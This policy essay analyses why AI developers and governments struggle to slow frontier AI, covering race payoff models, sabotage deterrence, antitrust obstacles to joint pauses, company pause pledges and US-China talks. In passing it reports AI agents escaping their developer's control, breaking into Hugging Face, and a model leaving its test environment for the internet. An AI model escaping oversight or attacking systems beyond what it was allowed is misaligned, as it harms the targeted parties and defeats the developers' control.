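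A different objection is that inventing a technology matters less than putting it to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities does. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, a country whose hospitals and factories make good use of last year's models may gain more than one that has the best models but uses them badly. Slowing frontier training would then do a country fairly little harm, since its businesses could keep adopting existing models.

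The slow adoption of AI is a good answer to fears about economic competition. It is less convincing about war and espionage, where a few dozen specialists with a better model might do great damage before the rest of the economy adopts it. Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Governments could also reduce the advantage of building AGI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the American think tank RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the danger of an all-out race on the expectation that the first country to build AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. Another RAND paper suggests that a country that loses the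 race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

In the first payoff table, resilience would raise the payoff of 1 for a developer that holds back alone and lower its rival's payoff of 4. If these payoffs became 2.2 and 2.8, both developers would hold back without any agreement. Governments can build resilience without anyone's permission, but securing power grids, banks and hospitals will take years, and no government can be sure what it is preparing for.

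### Spending a lead on safety

The second premise also allows for some restraint. A leader that is nine months ahead can in principle spend eight of those months on safety and still finish first. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China partly to allow more time for safety work. Lifland and his colleagues would rely on the lead only if negotiations with China failed, because the lead is far shorter than the slowdown they think is needed.

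The US lead over China doesn't allow any single US company to slow down alone, because it would lose its place to a domestic competitor long before a Chinese company caught up. A US law that slowed all US companies equally would solve that problem without a treaty. But extending the lead could also make China less willing to cooperate later.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule could make. It models three laboratories competing during the period when AI takes over AI research. The table shows the length of that period and the chance of a catastrophe.

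| | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three laboratories adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. About nine-tenths of that requirement comes from competition for the commercial prize. Most of the rest arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others.

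These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition in his model so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether real competition is that strong. The benefit of a common rule over a lone pledge is more believable than any of the numbers, because it follows from the fact that each laboratory keeps the rewards of speed but shares the danger.

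### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposed a way around the fourth premise that would not depend on promises. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any country's AI project to prevent that country from seizing dominance. States could begin with cyberattacks and, if necessary, go on to bomb data centers. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

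In the two-player example, sabotage is a harsher punishment than matching if it leaves a cheat with 0 instead of 2. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − p), and holding back is better once p exceeds one quarter, so a severe penalty can compensate for poor detection. But the threat has to be believable. If the victim would carry it out only half the time and otherwise do nothing, p must again exceed one half.

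Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of a strike would be believable. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves step by step, and it is unclear which step should provoke a strike. The strike might fail, or the target might rebuild elsewhere. It could also start a war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack. Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes.

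Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM too much by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so the attacker does not need to survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They propose fully automated AI research as the red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI, who criticized the plan in *Refining MAIM*, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

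A RAND team led by Iskander Rehman raised what may be the hardest objection to MAIM, that a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. If sabotage would leave it no worse off than holding back, a determined government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push such a government toward safer methods and force it to spend money protecting its data centers. That would slow the race, but rivals might have to sabotage projects repeatedly, risking war each time.

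Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. The comparison does not entirely support their case, because the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing. A government that bombed a data center could likewise expect its rival to hide the next one better, and might end up knowing less about the rival's work than it did before.

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing the threat of preventive attack with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja's approach overlaps with his, since they also want states to discuss red lines and agree on verification. They think fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspectors, and that wary rivals would never agree to a halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations. If governments accepted inspectors,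 an oversight body could also make war less likely by showing that a suspicious data center was harmless before anyone attacked it.

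## How commercial pressure works against restraint

An AI company that holds back alone can lose customers, staff, capital and influence. A payoff table combines these losses into a single number, but losing one makes it harder to keep the others.

### What a slower company loses

Most businesses rent AI models over the internet and pay for what they use. A programmer can often switch to a rival's model by changing a few lines of code, so an AI company whose best model is several months behind can lose business quickly. The customers who pay most for the best model are likely to leave first.

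Staff can leave almost as easily. Competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, according to Karpf. If a company stops building the most capable models, researchers who want to work on them have another reason to leave, and those who own shares in the company may expect the shares to lose value.

Slow growth is dangerous for AI companies because they commit to data centers years ahead. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. The company then expected to end 2025 with revenue at an annual rate of just over $20 billion, and it was losing billions. It can renegotiate or stretch out some of these deals, but it still needs its revenue to multiply, and a long pause would hold back revenue while payments were still due.

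Anthropic has more room for restraint. Karpf notes that by September 2026 it had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had already listed in Hong Kong in January.

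A stock market listing could make restraint easier, since shareholders' money does not have to be repaid. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to weigh its mission against profit. But a listed company's share price shows its employees and investors every day how the market values its decisions. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

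The least tangible loss from slowing down alone is influence. Amodei argues that the leading company can do more to pull others toward better safety practices, which implies that a leader who slows down alone gives up some of that influence. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in June, when it wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. The argument has some merit, but it is convenient for a company that wants to stay in front, because the company can cite almost any reason for slowing down as a reason to keep its lead.

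### One morning on the stock market

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when it announced the delay in training its next model, though they should have fallen if investors punish restraint. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports a rise of roughly 7% at the opening. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a Reuters report of an early rise of about 8%, to $98.85.

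The stock's 8% rise to $98.85 after the announcement does not show that investors like slowdowns. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile. They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, then gained more than 10% in a few days to reach about $91.50 before the announcement.

Other news could explain the rise. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI, which investors may have taken as a sign of its technical lead. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would bind competitors. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect model weights, so buyers knew the company was willing to accept such delays.

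A fair test would compare the change in Anthropic's share price with those of similar companies over the same hours, and repeat the comparison for several delays. Even then, investors who see a six-week delay as a small sacrifice to reduce the risk of an accident might react very differently to a year-long one.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down would lose much less if its rivals did the same, but an agreement to slow down together could be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026) explains why in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, typically including agreements to limit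 output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. A joint pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association argued that competitive bidding would lead to bad and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because most of the people at risk are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

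The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and its competitors pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Any company can resume when it likes |
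| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | Moderate, since one company's failed test still stops another's work | Courts may treat the contracts as a joint restraint |
| Companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Lawyers would probably advise against signing |
| A statute requires companies to stop at set thresholds | Low, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress would have to pass it |

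The drafters of a private agreement face a dilemma. Duties to notify competitors, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause believable, but they would also be evidence of an agreement.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that government mediation would help companies coordinate and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action against those three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and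 does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

The plaintiffs may well lose, because public support for a slowdown falls short of a binding agreement. But the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep future talks vague.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. An earlier Lawfare article proposed safe harbors, which would legally protect companies that coordinate within set conditions. New guidance would be the quickest of these remedies, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. An American waiver would not remove the legal risk abroad, since Europe has no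 equivalent for companies to request, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. A waiver limited to specified safety measures, with officials present at meetings and the minutes published, would be harder to abuse.

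Competition law is a good explanation for the lack of a private pause agreement, but it does little to explain the lack of a public rule, because American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together.

### Promises to stop alone

A company can slow down by itself without a waiver, and several have promised to do so if their models became too dangerous. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a framework setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

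The commitments were a promise to pause, but each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had reached it. Most of the large American signatories published a framework by the deadline of February 2025, while xAI had only a draft, which it finished that August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google the same year of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information, but nobody had the authority to decide whether they were right.

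Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

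OpenAI had allowed for a similar exception in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These revisions let a company continue when its competitors have not paused, which is when a promise to pause matters most. Both companies may still be right that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. They made the original promises when their models were far from the thresholds and the promises were easy to keep, and they rewrote the terms as the models came closer.

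The surviving commitments still have some effect. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it slowed development until it had the safeguards its framework required. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing development of one of its models because of cyber risks.

### What OpenAI says its pauses cost

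OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's slowdown that summer. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

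Some safety measures keep using computing power after they are introduced. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the number of chips stays the same, that cuts the monitored work by about a sixth. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A competitor with weaker monitoring could use that computing power for research or charge lower prices.

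Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. But by 2 September, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Anthropic had also paused training and would have METR review its own incidents. Some in the industry credited the employees' open letter with both pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped that next time companies would act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

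Another pause followed within weeks. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models from 20 September, after one escaped its test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026). Altman and Brockman later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

Outsiders cannot check how large that sacrifice was, and a company has an interest in exaggerating it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay names no outside verifier. Still, the pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can stop at all without losing its position. OpenAI stopped more than once in a close race and remained a leading developer. But it stopped to fix its own failures, which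 is much easier than waiting a year for safety research to catch up. Anthropic's delay in November was not a response to a failure, but the company planned it to last only weeks.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

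His main evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

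That is one executive's account of his own company, but there is public evidence too. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, OpenAI published a comparable framework, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to Constantin, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Criticism can create pressure as well, especially for a company that recruits on its reputation for safety. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan presents Amodei's proposed waiting period partly as an answer to such concerns. By then Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders,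 out of the teams that build its models.

But rivals mostly copy safety measures that are visible and fairly cheap. Applicants can see whether a company has published a framework or admitted evaluators, but they can't easily see whether it cut a safety test short. A long delay is visible but expensive, and a rival that doesn't copy it gains customers. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their safeguards, as the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies suggest. According to Parekh, Amodei calls Anthropic's recent measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so they are easy to reverse.

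Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy works best for the company in front, but that staying in front accelerates the whole field. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, the good example Anthropic sets may not make up for how much it speeds up AI development.

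### Would licensing protect the leaders?

A law that applied to every frontier company would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down alone, but it might also protect the companies that asked for it from competition. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made this objection in 2025, when Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. After he proposed in June 2026 that governments be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his plan to letting the makers of new drugs design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market.

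The worry that regulation favors large companies has a sound economic basis, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million, they add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training project but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one.

Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as an analysis in Lawfare notes, and his November proposals apply only to companies at or near it. For those companies, chips are a far higher barrier to entry than any license. This answers most of the objection for ordinary start-ups.

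Exempting developers below a size threshold does less to help a challenger that is about to catch up, because the rules would begin to apply just as it became a threat to the leaders. Testing rules are particularly hard on developers who publish their weights, since they cannot recall a model that later fails a test. A government could reduce these risks by writing the tests itself, funding them through a levy on the largest developers, and setting deadlines for its decisions. It should be especially wary of letting the leading companies set the threshold.

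In most models of an AI race, more competitors mean more danger, but Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In Gan's simulation, a shared rule that delayed three laboratories by up to a year reduced the risk slightly more than removing one of them did. That suggests a government could get at least as much safety by slowing every company equally as by letting licensing drive one out.

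## Why the United States and China have not agreed to a common body

An American law could slow every American company equally, but it would not apply to Chinese ones. The two governments would need an agreement to cover companies in both countries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but neither offered to let foreign inspectors into his country's data centers.

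### What the United States wants

The Trump administration opposes global AI regulation whether or not China is involved. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Two months earlier, in its AI Action Plan, the administration had complained that such bodies promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies were influencing their standards for surveillance technology.

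The Trump administration accepts some international checks. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. But the plan would not let anyone inspect AI developers.

A year later, the heads of American AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and Trump refused. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be "guardrails" but did not specify any.

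Trump was blunter on 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also compared fears about AI to climate change, which he has called a hoax. He was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety in early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

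The administration preferred an accord with American companies, which it announced on 29 September. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). There is a reasonable case for starting with American companies, because they can begin to carry out an accord the day after signing it, while a treaty could take years to negotiate, and because the accord does not rely on China to keep its word. However, the accord does not address Trump's own reason for not slowing down, that China might overtake the United States.

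### What China wants

China says it wants international AI governance with the United Nations at its center. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Premier Li Qiang went further at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would likely have its headquarters in the city. The organization would encourage joint research, help poorer countries build their own AI, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the same conference in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

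As proposed, the organization would set standards and share technology, so it is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe than to an inspection agency. It would have no power to inspect a Chinese developer or slow one down. The United States would therefore not have secured any pacing of frontier AI by joining.

China also has an interest in working through the UN. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where many developing countries share China's wish for easier access to AI, and China has a veto in the Security Council. In an American-led coalition, it would have neither advantage.

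China regards export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment as an attempt to hold back its development. In the 2023 initiative, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. At the two countries' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions. China thus treats access to chips as part of AI governance, while American officials treat it mainly as a matter of national security.

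### The September summit

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. They reached few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments put something about AI in writing.

China's version of the AI agreement is one of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two countries would establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet contains nearly the same terms, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White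 House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American change.

The incident channel is the more practical of the two measures. Suppose AI agents belonging to an American company escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A quick call from Washington might persuade Chinese officials that the attack was an accident, not an act of war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the channel a priority in meetings before the summit. But as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be to warrant a call, or what each side would tell the other. Even a channel that worked well would reduce the harm from accidents but would not slow the development that leads to them.

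Trump said that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about" AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that their summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This memorandum could matter more than the AI Dialogue if an AI accident looked like an attack.

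### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the wider summit, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump had also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but did not describe a mechanism, as EconoTimes noted.

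Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported only Xi's general call for human control and did not mention military operations, the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

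Xi had reached a narrower understanding with Joe Biden in November 2024, when the White House wrote that both leaders wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, but the evidence for it is weaker. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

The understanding would also be very hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that an officer approved a strike but could not tell whether she had thought about it or merely clicked on the computer's recommendation. Because the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, both countries could keep to it while developing more capable models as fast as they liked.

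### How far behind China is

Trump says the United States leads "by a lot" but gives no figure. Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, gives several figures, and others have also made estimates.

| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead | Amodei |
| Best models | The nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only American companies stopped | Scher and colleagues |
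| Best models | American models are at least several months ahead | Anthropic |
| Capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% in the United States, 15% in China | United Nations panel |
| Computing power of new chips | Huawei will produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | Anthropic |
| Chip technology | China is "probably many years behind" | Bessent, in AsiaOne |

Several of these sources have an interest in the answer. Amodei and Anthropic campaign for stricter export controls on Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy. But the estimates broadly agree that China is much further behind in chips than in models.

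Anthropic attributes this partly to the talent of Chinese researchers and partly to evasion. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At about $31,000 per H100, that could be as many as 80,000 chips, or two and a half times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in Southeast Asia and used thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models through distillation.

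A simpler explanation is that a single training run needs less compute than outsiders thought, as McCandlish's comments on the Claude models suggest. A Chinese company could manage a run below 10²⁶ FLOP even if it had far fewer chips than Anthropic.

A company with more chips can still run more experiments and serve more customers. Having more chips should help even more as AI agents take over research, because the agents run on chips. Anthropic argues that the United States could turn its advantage in chips into a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese companies from getting smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and distilling American models. A lead that size would give Chinese leaders more reason to want American companies to slow down, but might also make them less willing to accept a limit that kept China so far behind.

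### Two uses for a lead

Trump and Amodei draw different conclusions from the American lead in AI. Trump sees it as a reason to keep going, since he believes whoever finishes first will win, while Amodei sees it as time that American companies could use to work on safety. People who mainly fear Chinese dominance will tend to side with Trump, while those more worried about losing control of AI will want to use at least part of that time for safety.

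The American lead is too short to cover the full delay Amodei wants. If American companies are nine months ahead and delay their models by 18 months, the middle of his range, they will end up nine months behind, provided Chinese companies keep up their present speed.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as much as Anthropic says, they would also slow down without better American models to copy. American companies might then lose only part of their lead during a delay, although Chinese companies would have a stronger incentive to do more of their own research.

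Anthropic would rather widen the American lead over China first. It argues that in a close race, companies would skip safety tests to release models sooner, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that a commanding lead would let American companies be more careful and would improve the prospects for talks with China.

One problem is that Anthropic also expects "transformative" AI, its term for systems that would work like a country of geniuses in a data center, to arrive by 2028. The lead would therefore reach its full size at about the time the most dangerous systems appeared. Companies that wanted to slow down before then would have a smaller lead.

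Trump already believes that the United States is far ahead, and he gave this as his reason for not cooperating. A larger lead could make American safety talks with China less likely if he thinks there is nothing to gain from them.

### Chip controls and cooperation

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies through data centers in other countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls. As Anthropic had pointed out, American law until then covered the sale of advanced chips but not their remote use.

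A US rule now requires data centers to have a license for advanced chips if they use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though American-owned buyers can qualify for an exemption. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

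The same rule could help an oversight body, because to comply, data centers have to identify their large customers and those customers' owners, and inspectors would need the same information. But the United States designed the rule to deny China computing power, so Chinese officials have little reason to see it as a step toward common oversight.

Anthropic thinks chip controls give the United States leverage, because if China cannot make or buy enough chips, it will fall further behind and its leaders will have more reason to accept terms. But an essay in The Cairo Review argues that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China, and that a country under constant economic pressure will not help write them. The essay adds that American blacklists have made it harder for Chinese AI organizations to attend international conferences, where they could discuss safety with their foreign counterparts.

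The two sides also disagree about the danger the controls are meant to reduce. According to The Cairo Review, the companies building China's best models are civilian businesses with few or no military links. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of drones, which implies that the companies' civilian status hardly matters. Both claims can be true, since a civilian company can have military customers. American companies can have them too, which is one reason a limit on civilian AI alone would not satisfy either government.

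Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether the chip export controls work. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's and seems to be falling further behind. Executives of Chinese AI companies complain about the chip shortage, and one called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

The controls may not, however, give the United States leverage over the people who would sign an agreement. Nvidia can sell the H200, a less advanced chip, to China under license, but Bessent says there have been few orders because China is trying to build its own supply. Chinese companies may badly want American chips, but their government seems willing to accept slower progress to gain independence. If so, an offer of more chips would be worth less to Xi than to the companies.

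Chip export controls also provide leverage only if China can do something to have them lifted. Belfield's plan meets this condition by offering chips to countries that accept verification. Anthropic wants the controls tightened and enforced, but does not say what China would have to do to end them. The United States has shown it is willing to bargain over chips. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China in return for 25% of the revenue, but he did not ask for inspections or safety tests.

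A 2025 essay in the Cairo Review suggests that the United States build trust by relaxing controls on chips used mainly to run AI models rather than to train them. The idea is less attractive now because AI agents increasingly carry out AI research, and they need these chips to do it. Relaxing the controls could therefore speed up recursive self-improvement in China, even if the offer seemed to cover only everyday uses of AI.

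A safer bargain would link chips to monitoring. The United States could license a fixed number of chips for Chinese data centers that accepted inspectors or used slow connections between groups of chips. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn more about how Chinese companies use it. Chinese officials would surely ask to inspect American data centers in return. Trump's remark that "you don't open it up to each other" suggests he would refuse.

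### What Americans would have to believe

The United States and China have both allowed international inspectors into chemical plants since ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The convention lets companies limit what inspectors see in order to protect trade secrets. But neither country expected chemical weapons to decide which of them would be more powerful, whereas many officials now expect AI to do so.

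American officials would accept an AI inspectorate only if they believed it could find a secret Chinese training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP might be large enough to detect, at least for now. Chip smuggling makes detection harder, because inspectors cannot account for chips if they don't know how many there are. Chinese companies would also have to declare chips they obtained in violation of American law. They would be tempted to hide them unless the United States promised an amnesty, which would be awkward for an administration that is prosecuting smugglers.

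China has used arms-control talks to protest about other matters, which is a reason to doubt that it would keep to a treaty. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, and an inspectorate would need to keep operating during such disputes. Evading export controls is poor evidence that China would break a treaty, because China never agreed to the controls.

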